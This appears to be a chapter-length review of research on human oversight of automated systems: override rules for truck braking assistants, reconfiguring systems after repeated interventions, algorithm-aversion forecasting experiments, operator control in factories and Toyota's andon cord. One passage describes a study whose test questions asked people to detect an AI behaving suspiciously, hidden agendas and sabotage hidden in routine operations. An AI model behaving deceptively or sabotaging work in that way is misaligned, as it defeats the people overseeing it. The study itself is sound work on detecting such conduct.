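For safety, they preferred not to let the driver switch the system off at all in ordinary motorway driving. But because false alarms occur at roadworks, they proposed letting the driver switch it off for about as long as it takes to get through, followed by a wait before switching it off again. At low speeds the driver could switch it off freely, but it would come back on as soon as the car sped up.

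Regulators and manufacturers then argued about when the emergency braking system should switch back on. A proposal before the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards would have reactivated it once the truck exceeded 30 km/h. OICA's *UN R131*, a counter-proposal from the international association of vehicle manufacturers, asked for reactivation only after 15 minutes of continuous driving above 70 km/h. A truck in slow traffic might never have met that condition. The final rule is simpler and reactivates the system 15 minutes after the driver switches it off. The UN's announcement, which the suppliers' association reprinted as CLEPA's *UN to strengthen and extend use of Advanced Emergency Braking System*, predicts that the system will in practice be on almost permanently. The UN requirements apply to new types of vehicle from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028,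 according to the German transport ministry in BMDV's *emergency braking systems*.

A timed interruption is now a legal requirement, at least for one control in one kind of vehicle. At 80 km/h a truck covers 20 kilometers in 15 minutes, far more than it needs to pass a motorway entry. The rule prevents unprotected trips of several hours, but a driver can still hit a traffic jam within those 20 kilometers. Trucks built to the older standard also keep the older switch.

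### From repeated overrides to a lasting change

Herrmann takes repeated interventions, such as a driver pressing the button at every motorway entry, as a sign that the system needs reconfiguring. He also describes how an organization can move from such a pattern to a new configuration.

The system first has to record each intervention and its effects, and people should add a comment on why they intervened. Without the comment, two delayed orders look the same in a log even if the manager delayed one because of a storm and the other because the yard was full. Then somebody has to notice when the same type of intervention keeps happening. The software can flag it, but Herrmann makes management responsible for asking whether it has become too common.

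The people involved then look for the cause, preferably together. When a car keeps parking on the soil around a tree, its sensors may be unable to detect the spot, its camera may be dirty, or the software may detect the soil but not treat it as something to avoid. The fix depends on the cause and could be cleaning the camera or changing the software. Herrmann asks that the system explain which data and factors it used, since users can't otherwise find the weakness.

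The system itself, technical experts, or users can propose a lasting change. End-user development can be as simple as ticking a box that makes a temporary threshold permanent. Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling suggest that the interface show users their recent interventions as a starting point, instead of an empty settings page. Users who don't want to make the change themselves can leave it to a "gardener", a colleague with more experience in modifying the system.

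The last step is approval, which Herrmann reserves for people. Depending on who is affected, either an authorized person decides or the users negotiate. Everyone who uses the system then needs to know about the change, because it also alters what future interventions do. For example, a household that presses the party button several evenings a week may make the later shutdown the default. The button could then restore the early shutdown for a quiet night.

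The brake assistant shows why approval shouldn't be a formality. Herrmann suggests that the system could use location data to suppress automatic braking at all motorway entries, with a clear warning signal in the cab. Frequent button presses in the log wouldn't be enough to justify this change, because they show only that drivers wanted the assistant off, and the drivers may have wanted to follow too closely. In that case the company would make a bad habit permanent at the places where cars cut in. Whoever approves the change would need to know what happened after each press, especially how often the assistant would have braked without cause. The German test drives give some reason to expect that such braking would be rare.

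### One machine, many users

Most of the steps above exist because other people use the same system. The simplest case is Herrmann's office coffee machine, where one drinker's setting for extra water can carry over to the next person's cup. Each person could have a profile, but Herrmann notes that personal settings may be too expensive or unwanted. Without them, the next drinker must be able to rely on the machine being at its usual settings.

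A good interface would ask the first drinker what she means. She might want more water in this cup only, more water in every cup from now on, or the amount she chose last week. Only the second choice applies to her colleagues, so they should have a say in it.

Herrmann says that if almost all users add water, it's time to think about changing the preset amount. He doesn't say how to count them, and the result depends on the method. Imagine an office of ten in which one person drinks six cups a day with extra water, and the other nine each drink one cup at the preset strength. Extra water is added to 6 of 15 cups, or 40%, although only one person in ten wants it. A company that counts interventions will adapt its systems to whoever intervenes most. Counting people is fairer here, but it could give too little weight to someone who overrides an order because only they know about the road.

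Even a temporary change can cause conflict. Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling imagine a home where the blinds go up at eight every morning. A teenager who wants to sleep keeps them down until two in the afternoon, and if his intervention covers the whole house, the rest of the family oversleeps. Limiting it to his bedroom solves the problem. Such a limit doesn't help when one resident closes the blinds against the heat and another in the same room needs daylight to work. Herrmann and his colleagues would then make the intervention visible to both residents and let them negotiate, or let one intervene in the other's intervention.

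### What it costs

The first drawback is effort. Herrmann doesn't want people to monitor a system in detail or correct it repeatedly, and says a system that needs this should be replaced or reconfigured. Too much suspicion adds work and worsens the combined performance of people and machine. He accepts that the benefit of an intervention must exceed the effort, but has no measurements of either. A manager needs only seconds to put a two-day hold on an order, but the later steps of writing down the reason, discussing it with colleagues and getting a new rule approved may take hours. A company will want to spend that time only on situations that recur.

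Local changes can also make a shared system inconsistent between sites. If five warehouses each adapt the same ordering software, the company ends up with five versions. Some differences will reflect local conditions, and others the preferences of whoever was manager at the time. An employee who moves to another site can no longer assume that the software will behave as she expects, and an update that works at head office may fail at a site that has changed its rules. Herrmann proposes that management set rules on who may initiate which interventions, and under what conditions. These rules restore consistency but remove some of the freedom that made local adaptation possible.

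Changes can have side effects outside the system. When a homeowner overrides a burglar alarm, the security company must be able to verify that the resident, not a burglar, did it. For false alarms from a fall detector, Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling sketch a reset that requires a five-digit code within one minute and works only once an hour. Alternatively, the resident can open a video link so that the service's staff can see that she is all right. The code protects her privacy better, but the video gives the staff better evidence, because a person who has fallen and is confused might still manage to type the code and cancel the rescue she needs.

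The log is itself a privacy risk, because a record of when people switched off a sensor and which entries they deleted can reveal more about them than ordinary usage data. At work, it may also discourage people from intervening. Herrmann thinks many employees will dare to reject an AI's result only if their organization backs them, and a log that a supervisor can read might be used either to justify their decisions or to find fault with them.

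Finally, interventions are rare by design, so people get little practice. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling admit that this makes interventions stressful and prone to error, which is the problem Bainbridge described for backup operators, on a smaller scale. They propose making interventions easy to reverse. That works for a thermostat setting or an order still in a queue, but not for a truck collision.

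### What people asked for when they oversaw an AI

All these designs come from researchers thinking about users. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) instead asked people who had just tried to oversee an AI. They held workshops with twelve participants who had grading experience, in two computer science groups and two psychology groups. The AI had awarded points for student answers to two exercises, with 41 answers to each. Participants had 20 minutes to check its work on paper, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

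Most participants started grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI, but reported falling back into old grading habits because of how the answers were laid out. The participants found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. On reflection, they preferred to check only some of the answers, such as those with no points or full points, unusual ones, and those from students just below the pass mark.

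Participants wanted four things from an interface. It should make their role and responsibilities clear. It should also show how the AI reached its decisions and where it was weak, for example through confidence scores, so that one participant could "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to have contact with others, which ranged from discussing odd answers with fellow graders to interacting with an AI that appeared as a dancing penguin. The researchers warn that a humanlike AI might make its overseers less critical.

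In a second session the groups built paper models of the interface they would like, and several limited what they could do with it. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because with it they would be inclined to go through every answer. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants also discussed having the AI grade again with new instructions instead of correcting the points by hand. In Herrmann's terms, they were moving from level 2, changing single decisions, to level 3, changing the rule behind those decisions.

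Schmidt and Herrmann wanted interventions to be quick and easy to start, but the workshops suggest that if correcting a single case is the easiest thing to do, conscientious people may spend all their time on single cases and never get to the rule that produces the errors. With fewer direct controls, however, overseers have less power. An overseer who can only ask for a new grade depends on the AI to get it right the second time, and a new instruction may change the grades of students whose answers nobody has looked at. Participants wanted to see the overall effect of a new instruction immediately, for instance on the distribution of points.

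Overseers may find meaning in work that doesn't make oversight more accurate. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more than the others in the group. Another looked for answers that had received too many points and felt bad about taking them away. If overseers follow these feelings, they will correct the AI's harsh mistakes and leave the generous ones. A university might accept this because it considers wrongly failing a student worse than wrongly passing one, but it should make that decision openly rather than leave it to the graders' moods.

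The participants were aged 20 to 32, and most were students or doctoral researchers. They worked on the task for 20 minutes, while real overseers may do it for years. Nobody built the interfaces they sketched or tested whether they would help people catch more errors. The workshops are therefore better evidence of how oversight feels, and of how easily people slip back into doing the machine's job, than of which design works.

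## Laboratory experiments on feeling in control and correcting the machine

The graders in the workshops described how overseeing an AI felt. Such reports are easy to collect, but they may reflect what people know about the task more than what they experienced. For example, someone who has just watched a computer do all the work is unlikely to claim she did it herself. Psychologists who study the sense of agency therefore also use an indirect measure called *intentional binding*.

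When a person deliberately presses a key and a tone follows a moment later, she tends to perceive the two events as closer together in time than they were. *Temporal binding past the Libet clock* gives the example of an old smartphone that opens an app after a slight delay. Someone who taps the icon judges the tap to be later, and the opening of the app to be earlier, than if either had happened alone. The review *Decoding time from space* describes the standard experiment, in which participants watch a rotating pointer and use it to report when they pressed the key or heard the tone. Other experimenters ask participants how long the interval was.

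People judge the interval between a movement and its effect to be longer when the movement is involuntary, even if it is physically similar to a voluntary one and has the same effect. Researchers therefore take a shorter judged interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, or feeling of responsibility for the effect.

### Four settings of an autopilot

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this measure to test how automation affects the feeling of control. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular flying expertise, supervised a simulated aircraft. Occasionally another aircraft appeared on the flight path, and the computer marked it with a red circle. Someone then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to apply it. After a delay, a message showed whether this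 had resolved the conflict.

The researchers varied who chose the heading, who set it and who pressed the button. With full operator control, the participant did all three. In the next condition, the computer chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button. In the third, the computer also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. With full automation, the participant just watched. Each person did nine trials in each condition, with delays of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. After every trial, participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver, also from 0 to 3.

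With each step up in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and felt less that they had caused the maneuver. In three of the four settings, the delay began with the same button press, but participants still judged it to be longer when the computer had made the decision beforehand. Confirming a machine's choice apparently feels less like one's own act than making the choice, even though the machine can't act without the confirmation. An "approve" button may therefore give the warehouse manager the final say over every order without making her feel that the orders are hers.

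The full automation result is harder to interpret because participants pressed nothing and judged the delay from a light and a sound that marked the computer's action. Some of the difference may therefore come from timing a different kind of event. At the shortest delay, the automation setting made no significant difference to the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding occurs only within a time window that depends on the task, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

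The two measures also agreed closely. Within participants, the correlation between judged delay and rated causation averaged −0.84. But each correlation rests on only four points, one for each setting. Any two measures that both change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four settings, whether or not they measure the same experience.

The experiment was small, and the researchers left for later work the question of whether people who feel more in control also fly better. They also did not measure whether participants would notice and reject a bad heading, which is what a company usually wants from a person who approves a machine's suggestions.

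Researchers also disagree about what binding measures. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, more recent studies have found about as much binding without intended actions as with them. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research suggesting that binding depends on seeing one event as the cause of another, whoever caused it. If so, the longer estimates in the flight task may show only that participants saw a weaker causal link between the button press and the result. The ratings, which don't depend on binding, agree with the estimates, but they have the weakness that made researchers want an indirect measure.

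### Warnings and announcements

*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) reports a larger and simpler online experiment with 180 people recruited through a university's student mailing list. One group pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone between 1.25 and 2.25 seconds later. A second group pressed the key when the computer alerted them, and for a third group the computer triggered the tone itself. Participants then reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice.

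On average, participants who acted freely underestimated the interval by 29 milliseconds, those whom the computer had alerted overestimated it by 31 milliseconds, and those who only watched overestimated it by 84 milliseconds. The order matches the flight experiment, but the effect is small. The largest difference between group averages was 113 milliseconds, while the estimates within each group had a standard deviation of around 400 milliseconds.

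Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during the task. The extra load made a difference only in the group that the computer alerted, where the average error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds. A busy person may therefore be especially likely to lose the feeling of control when acting on a machine's prompt. But load had a more general effect in Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes's *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), which used shorter delays, and binding was strongest with little automation and a light load.

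Zanatto and colleagues concluded from the online experiment that a system should give people information roughly two seconds before they have to intervene. The evidence for this number is weak because they varied the time between the keypress and the tone and didn't test different amounts of warning before the keypress.

Besides warning a person to act, a system can announce what it is about to do. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) tested such announcements in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task. The messages made participants more willing to accept what the system did and improved their performance. They also strengthened participants' sense of agency, according to a later summary in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023).

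This is encouraging for designers, because an announcement is easy to add and the machine can keep doing all the same work. But the result doesn't establish that people performed better *because* they felt more in control. People who know what the system will do next can prepare for it, and this alone could improve both their performance and their sense of control.

Vantrepotte and colleagues then tested whether the quality of the system matters. The final analysis included 34 participants, who had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and avoid it. On some trials, the computer made the choice and the participant had to press the key it had selected. On half the trials, the computer also displayed its confidence. Participants' time estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency when the system displayed this information. The system's reliability affected their sense of agency only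 when they could see its confidence. Participants also found the more reliable systems more acceptable.

### Feeling more control while having less

Automation can increase people's feeling of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked people to follow a moving target on a screen with a joystick. The researchers didn't tell them that the computer was also moving the cursor closer to the center of the target. In one setting, it always removed a third of the participant's error. Participants rated their control higher with this help than without it. In a second experiment with more help, ratings began to fall only once the computer did more than 90% of the correcting.

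The participants didn't know about the help, which may explain part of the result. However, *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews similar experiments, including one in which participants felt more in control even though they knew a computer was assisting them. In another, people moving a dot in a game felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command.

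The results probably differ from those of the flight experiment because of what people could see. The autopilot visibly took over whole steps of the task, whereas the joystick users kept moving their hands and saw the cursor go roughly where they wanted. People seem to judge their control partly by how much they contribute and partly by whether they get the result they intended. A machine that improves the result without their noticing can therefore make them feel more in control when they actually have less.

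Pagliari and colleagues observe that such illusions of control are common when people work with machines, and they think designers should weigh the ethical objections against benefits such as keeping an operator engaged enough to notice a fault. The objections are serious when the operator has to answer for the outcome. If she wrongly believes she is steering, she may accept the blame for something the machine did, and she has less reason to ask for a control that works.

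### How a small adjustment changes people's choices

Whether people feel in control of a machine matters to companies partly because people can refuse to use it. In earlier experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred human forecasts, even when they had also seen that the human forecasts were worse. They called this *algorithm aversion*. Their 2016 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output.

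Participants had to predict real American high school students' percentiles on a standardized math test, meaning the percentage of test-takers who had scored lower than each student. For each student they saw nine facts, such as family background, favorite subject and how many friends weren't going to college. They could use a statistical model based on the same facts, and the researchers told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

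Before making 20 forecasts, most participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts and their own. The researchers varied what changes those who chose the model could make to its forecasts. The table shows how many people chose the model in the first two studies.

| Study | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (laboratory) | None | 32% |
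| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| 2 (online) | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | 68% |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |

The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816. In both, the groups that could adjust the model made smaller errors on average and earned more money than the group that couldn't. They did better because more of their members used the model, and people who relied on their own judgment instead were less accurate.

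The most surprising result is how little the size of the permitted change mattered. The researchers had reasoned that people dislike algorithms because they can't tolerate errors they know will occur, and might accept one if they could step in when it seemed wrong. But a change of two percentiles can't do much about an average error of 17.5. Even if every change were in the right direction, the average error would still be about 15.5. People also didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed. Those limited to two percentiles moved forecasts by 1.3 on average, and those limited to ten moved them by five.

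Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome but not necessarily much. The results fit that conclusion, though the researchers inferred it from people's choices and didn't measure how much control participants felt. Participants who couldn't adjust the model had to choose between its forecasts and their own, while those who could adjust it, even by only two percentiles, could choose the model and still put some of their own judgment into the official forecast. People may have been reacting to no longer having to choose one or the other, which a small adjustment makes possible as well as a large one.

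Being allowed to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In an experiment with about 2,000 people, the researchers offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others a person's. Permission to adjust them by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person's from 21% to 41%. The researchers also replicated the main result with a different forecasting task. They again found that the amount of adjustment allowed hardly mattered, this time by limiting how many forecasts people could change.

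These results cover adjustment limits from 2 to 10 percentiles. The researchers acknowledge that a limit of 1 might have put people off and that a limit of 20 might have attracted more. They also can't rule out a slight difference between limits of 2 and 10.

### Whether acceptance survives experience

A person who accepts a model before using it might abandon it after seeing it fail. The third study, with 818 online participants, therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to ten percentiles, or adjust them freely. Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round.

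Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, and about equally so whether or not the size of their adjustments was limited. About 30% of them then chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged before. Being allowed to change the model seems to have made people think better of it. But the gap may also have arisen because people who had used the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't had a chance to find out how bad their forecasts were.

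Average errors in the second round depended on the method people chose:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The difference between limited adjustment and the unchanged model was not significant, so small changes neither helped nor harmed the forecasts much, but larger changes made them worse. Because people chose their own method, the results in the table could reflect differences between the people. However, the researchers had randomly assigned which kind of adjustment to offer each person, and the group offered limited adjustment also did better than the group offered unlimited adjustment.

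The errors in the table also show roughly how much less accurate adjustments can make the model's forecasts before they cancel the benefit of more people using it. If 47% of a group use the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves, as in the second study, the group's average error is 21.5 percentiles. If the right to adjust raises the share using the model to 70%, the group still does better as long as the adjusted forecasts are off by less than 20.3 percentiles on average, which is about two more than the unadjusted model.

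The benefit depends on people being free to reject the model. In the first round of the third study, participants could not reject it, and those who had to use it unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust it freely. A company that can impose an algorithm therefore gains no accuracy from letting people alter it in this way. However, Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees who have to use an imperfect algorithm may become dissatisfied or press for a change.

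### A monitor who makes the forecasts worse

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task and model with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, but gave them a different choice. Participants chose between recommendations from the model and from another person, and could not rely on their own forecasts alone. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average. The researchers had selected the human forecasts to be within two percentiles of the model's, so participants received almost the same number either way.

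One group delegated the decision completely, so the recommendation became their forecast. The other group monitored the recommendations and could change each one as much as they liked. People who delegated chose the model 66% of the time, and the right to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. Earlier studies also found an increase, but a much larger one. One likely reason for the difference is that a clear majority already preferred the model. Another is that choosing the human source also meant giving up one's own judgment, so the right to adjust gave people less reason to choose the model over the human.

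The monitors rated their confidence in their forecasts at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for people who couldn't change anything. But their forecasts were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against the other group's 17.4. The monitors adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw.

Monitors also did not focus their changes on the worst recommendations. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Monitors adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the rest, so about 24% of all adjustments went to the worst quarter, slightly less than the 25% expected from picking at random. When monitors changed one of the worst recommendations, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others.

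The task helps to explain this failure. The monitors saw the same nine facts as the model. A very large error usually means that a student did much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nothing on the screen showed which students these were. The monitors also received no feedback during the experiment, so they couldn't learn which of their changes had helped. The researchers withheld it deliberately, because in many real uses nobody knows for some time whether a decision was right.

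The two teams' accuracy results are compatible, because whether human involvement "improves accuracy" in this task depends on the comparison. People who adjust the model are more accurate than people who reject it and guess for themselves. People who adjust it freely are somewhat less accurate than the model alone, as was also true in the first round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third study.

The Swiss participants nevertheless wanted people to stay involved. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova suggest that the participants either didn't realize that monitoring could reduce accuracy or were willing to accept lower accuracy in exchange for human oversight.

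### Questions the AI gets wrong

Current AI systems are more complex than a statistical model for test scores, and they can also explain their answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and such an AI could do better together than either alone. They assembled 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

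On the questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then tried using each side's confidence to send each question to the AI or the humans, whichever seemed more likely to get it right. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

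The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect system for assigning questions could have added only about nine points. The AI's confidence was little help in finding those questions, since it was often just as confident when it was wrong. On deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An interface that points people to low-confidence cases, as the graders in the workshops wanted, would have been of little use for deception.

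The researchers also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident by showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. About two thirds of the total gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, which made up less than 40% of the set.

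The test used only 122 questions, so it may have missed a gain where the AI's answers were wrong. Still, the extra help mostly moved people toward the AI's correct answers, which a company could have had without involving people. Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to overreliance. Participants tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, they used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking for themselves.

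Another method was to have the AI split a question into parts and give people the parts it was least sure about. This avoided the uneven pattern and helped with long texts and with searching for facts, but it did not help people detect deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to the main question.

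People did best on a set of questions about hidden agendas, where their majority vote scored 83.3% and the AI scored 81.7%. They were good at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. In another set, people recognized warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. The participants were not experts, but they could draw on their own experience of dealing with people to answer these questions.

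### People without local knowledge

None of these experiments gave participants a fact about a particular case that the machine lacked. In the forecasting studies, the researchers gave the person and the model the same information. This allows a clean comparison of judgment, but the poor results of the monitors in Zurich don't show that a warehouse manager who knows about a closed road would also do harm.

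Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that when forecasters have important information the algorithm doesn't have, large adjustments may sometimes make forecasts more accurate, and tightly limiting them may then not help. They would particularly like to see research with professional forecasters. Xu and colleagues likewise expect that experts could produce a very different result, especially on questions that require specialized knowledge.

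Expertise alone may not be enough. Sele and Chugunova point out that experts might rely less on recommendations than the students in their experiment did, and so lose some of the accuracy that comes from following a good model. An experienced teacher who predicts strangers' test scores from nine facts may be more confident than the students in Zurich, but only a teacher who knows the pupils also has more information.

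The experiments also leave out most of what happens at work over time. Participants spent minutes or hours on a task, so they couldn't lose a skill through lack of practice, and none of them had to answer to a customer or a supervisor for an override. They also couldn't change the model. Someone who noticed that it always underestimated a certain kind of student could correct those forecasts one at a time, but couldn't turn the correction into a rule. The experiments therefore don't test the claim that people gradually adapt a system to local conditions.

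Researchers could fairly easily add local knowledge to the experiment by telling participants that two of the 20 students had been ill on the day of the test. Without this information, the model might put one of them at the 70th percentile when the true result was the 30th. The researchers could then see whether participants save their large adjustments for those two students and leave the other 18 alone. A participant limited to adjustments of two percentiles could do almost nothing with what she knew, and her forecast for that student would still be off by at least 38 percentiles. Yet permission to make adjustments that small was enough to get most people to accept the model.

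## Field studies of factory operators and building occupants

People who have worked beside a machine for years know things about it that no computer has recorded. For example, machinists used to follow a cut partly by touch and vibration. Newer machine tools cut by program under heavy metal hoods, but some machinists have learned to hear slight changes in tone through the noise and stop jobs that are about to go wrong. Attewell, Huey and colleagues (1995) describe this skill in *Emerging Technologies in Work Design* and warn that a simple analysis of the machinist's tasks might miss it.

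The participants in the forecasting experiments had no knowledge of this kind, but factory operators often have it. So do people in offices and homes, who can tell better than any sensor whether they are too hot.

### Letting operators fix the machines

Factories can divide responsibility for machine faults in two ways. Under *specialist control*, operators run and watch the machines, and specialists such as engineers deal with problems. Under *operator control*, the operators handle most problems themselves. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) noted in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* that specialist control was more common. They followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines as their jobs were redesigned from specialist to operator control.

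Downtime, the time machines stand idle, fell after the change, especially on machines with more varied faults. Operators also found the work itself more satisfying and felt under less pressure, even though they had taken on more responsibility. In a theoretical paper from the same year, *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) treated control and responsibility for production as separate features of an operator's job, with different effects on strain and satisfaction. Bainbridge's backup operators had the responsibility but very little to do until something failed.

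The larger gain on machines with varied faults fits the argument that designers can't plan for everything. If a machine always fails in the same way, the company can write down the fix or automate it, so it matters less who operates the machine. But the machines with varied faults may also have gained more because they had more downtime to begin with. If the redesign cut every machine's downtime by a third, a machine that had been idle for 90 minutes a shift would gain 30 minutes, while one that had been idle for 15 would gain only 5.

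The redesign gave operators more knowledge as well as more authority, because it included training in basic maintenance and fault correction. They may also have worked differently because researchers were taking an interest in them.

The usual warning that attention from researchers can affect results comes from the Hawthorne studies, a series of American factory experiments that began in the 1920s. Output rose when the researchers improved working conditions and again when they later made them worse. In a chapter of Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004), Wall, Wood and Leach recount one explanation, that supervisors were easygoing during the experiments and let the workers set their own pace. If so, the workers' control over their pace caused some of the effect that people attributed to attention.

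### Shorter stoppages or fewer of them

Operator control could reduce downtime in two ways, and a 1991 follow-up to the job redesign separated them by breaking downtime into its parts:

Downtime = number of stoppages × average length of a stoppage

Operators who fix a fault themselves don't have to wait for an engineer, which makes each stoppage shorter but doesn't reduce the number. If they also learn what causes the faults, they can prevent some of them. Suppose a machine stops ten times a shift for 12 minutes each time, and half of that is waiting. Without the waiting, downtime falls from 120 minutes to 60. If the operator also learns to prevent four of the ten stoppages, it falls to 36.

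A company could get the first gain by stationing an engineer next to the machine, without relying on operators' knowledge. The second gain is much better evidence that operators know something useful.

In *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992) studied a robotics line over 101 shifts before operators took on more responsibility for faults and 127 shifts afterwards. The line's working time improved progressively after the change. At first, stoppages became shorter because operators responded more quickly, and later the operators also began to prevent faults. A company that judged such a change after a few weeks would probably see only the shorter stoppages.

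The researchers had not planned this change, which happened because a new payment system led operators to take on more of the fault management. Attention from researchers is therefore a less likely explanation. The timing also makes it less likely, since the novelty of being studied should wear off. However, the payment system is itself a confound, because operators may have already known how to prevent some faults and only now had a reason to do it.

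Operators sometimes need more than the authority to deal with faults. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001) describes a British case in which operators of complex machines had been given more responsibility for faults, but performance had not improved as expected. The researchers suspected a lack of feedback, and arranged for operators to get specific, timely information about the faults they could correct themselves. Operators then called engineers out less often, and the machines spent more time in use. Call-outs continued to fall over time.

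The operators reported that knowledge spread more widely and that they were less likely to make expensive mistakes, but they reported no change in motivation. This also counts against the idea that attention simply made people try harder. The monitors in Zurich had received no feedback on their corrections.

Knowledge can also stay with one person. On one production line, paperboard trays kept tipping over and falling. The operators cleared them away and restarted the machines, but the fault returned seven minutes later. At the shift handover, one operator said he knew the problem and wiped the conveyor belt with a wet sponge, and the fault didn't recur for the rest of the shift. A systematic analysis later found that dust from the trays had made the belt slippery, so the trays turned slightly less than the intended 90 degrees. His colleagues had the authority to intervene and did so constantly,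 but they were only dealing with the fault's effects.

### The andon cord

Toyota tries to turn this kind of discovery into a routine. An assembly-line worker who notices something wrong pulls a rope or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a signboard called an *andon*. According to a Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the supervisor then hurries to the station to help, while the line keeps moving as far as the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends. If they haven't solved the problem by then, the line stops.

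When a worker pulls the cord, production stops unless the supervisor prevents it within a short time. This is the opposite of a system that carries on unless somebody vetoes it in time. Workers can therefore pull the cord on fairly weak evidence, because a false alarm usually takes a minute of the supervisor's time and doesn't interrupt production.

Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) recounts that Toyota traces the principle to a 1924 automatic loom that stopped by itself when it detected certain problems, so one person could look after several looms. A worker with a cord can also report problems that a machine's designer didn't think of, such as a strange noise or a part that doesn't look right.

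The quick response is expensive because it requires many team leaders. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a Toyota plant in Japan, where the visitor counted an average of one team leader for every eight workers. He saw workers pull the cords almost constantly and a leader arrive within seconds, and the line stopped only once during his visit. A company that installed the cords without adding team leaders would have either a line that kept stopping or workers who learned not to pull the cords.

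The pull changes only one car. For it to improve the system, someone has to find the cause and change the *work standard*, the agreed way of doing the job. Suppose a clip keeps coming loose, and the leader presses it back in each time. That gets the cars out but doesn't stop the clip from coming loose on later cars. If the team finds that the clip holds when the worker fits it before the panel, it can rewrite the standard. That reconfiguration should stop the pulls for that problem. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) lists learning from the problem as the last step in its sequence. It is also the easiest step to skip. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) notes that a company can respond quickly to the same problem every day without improving anything.

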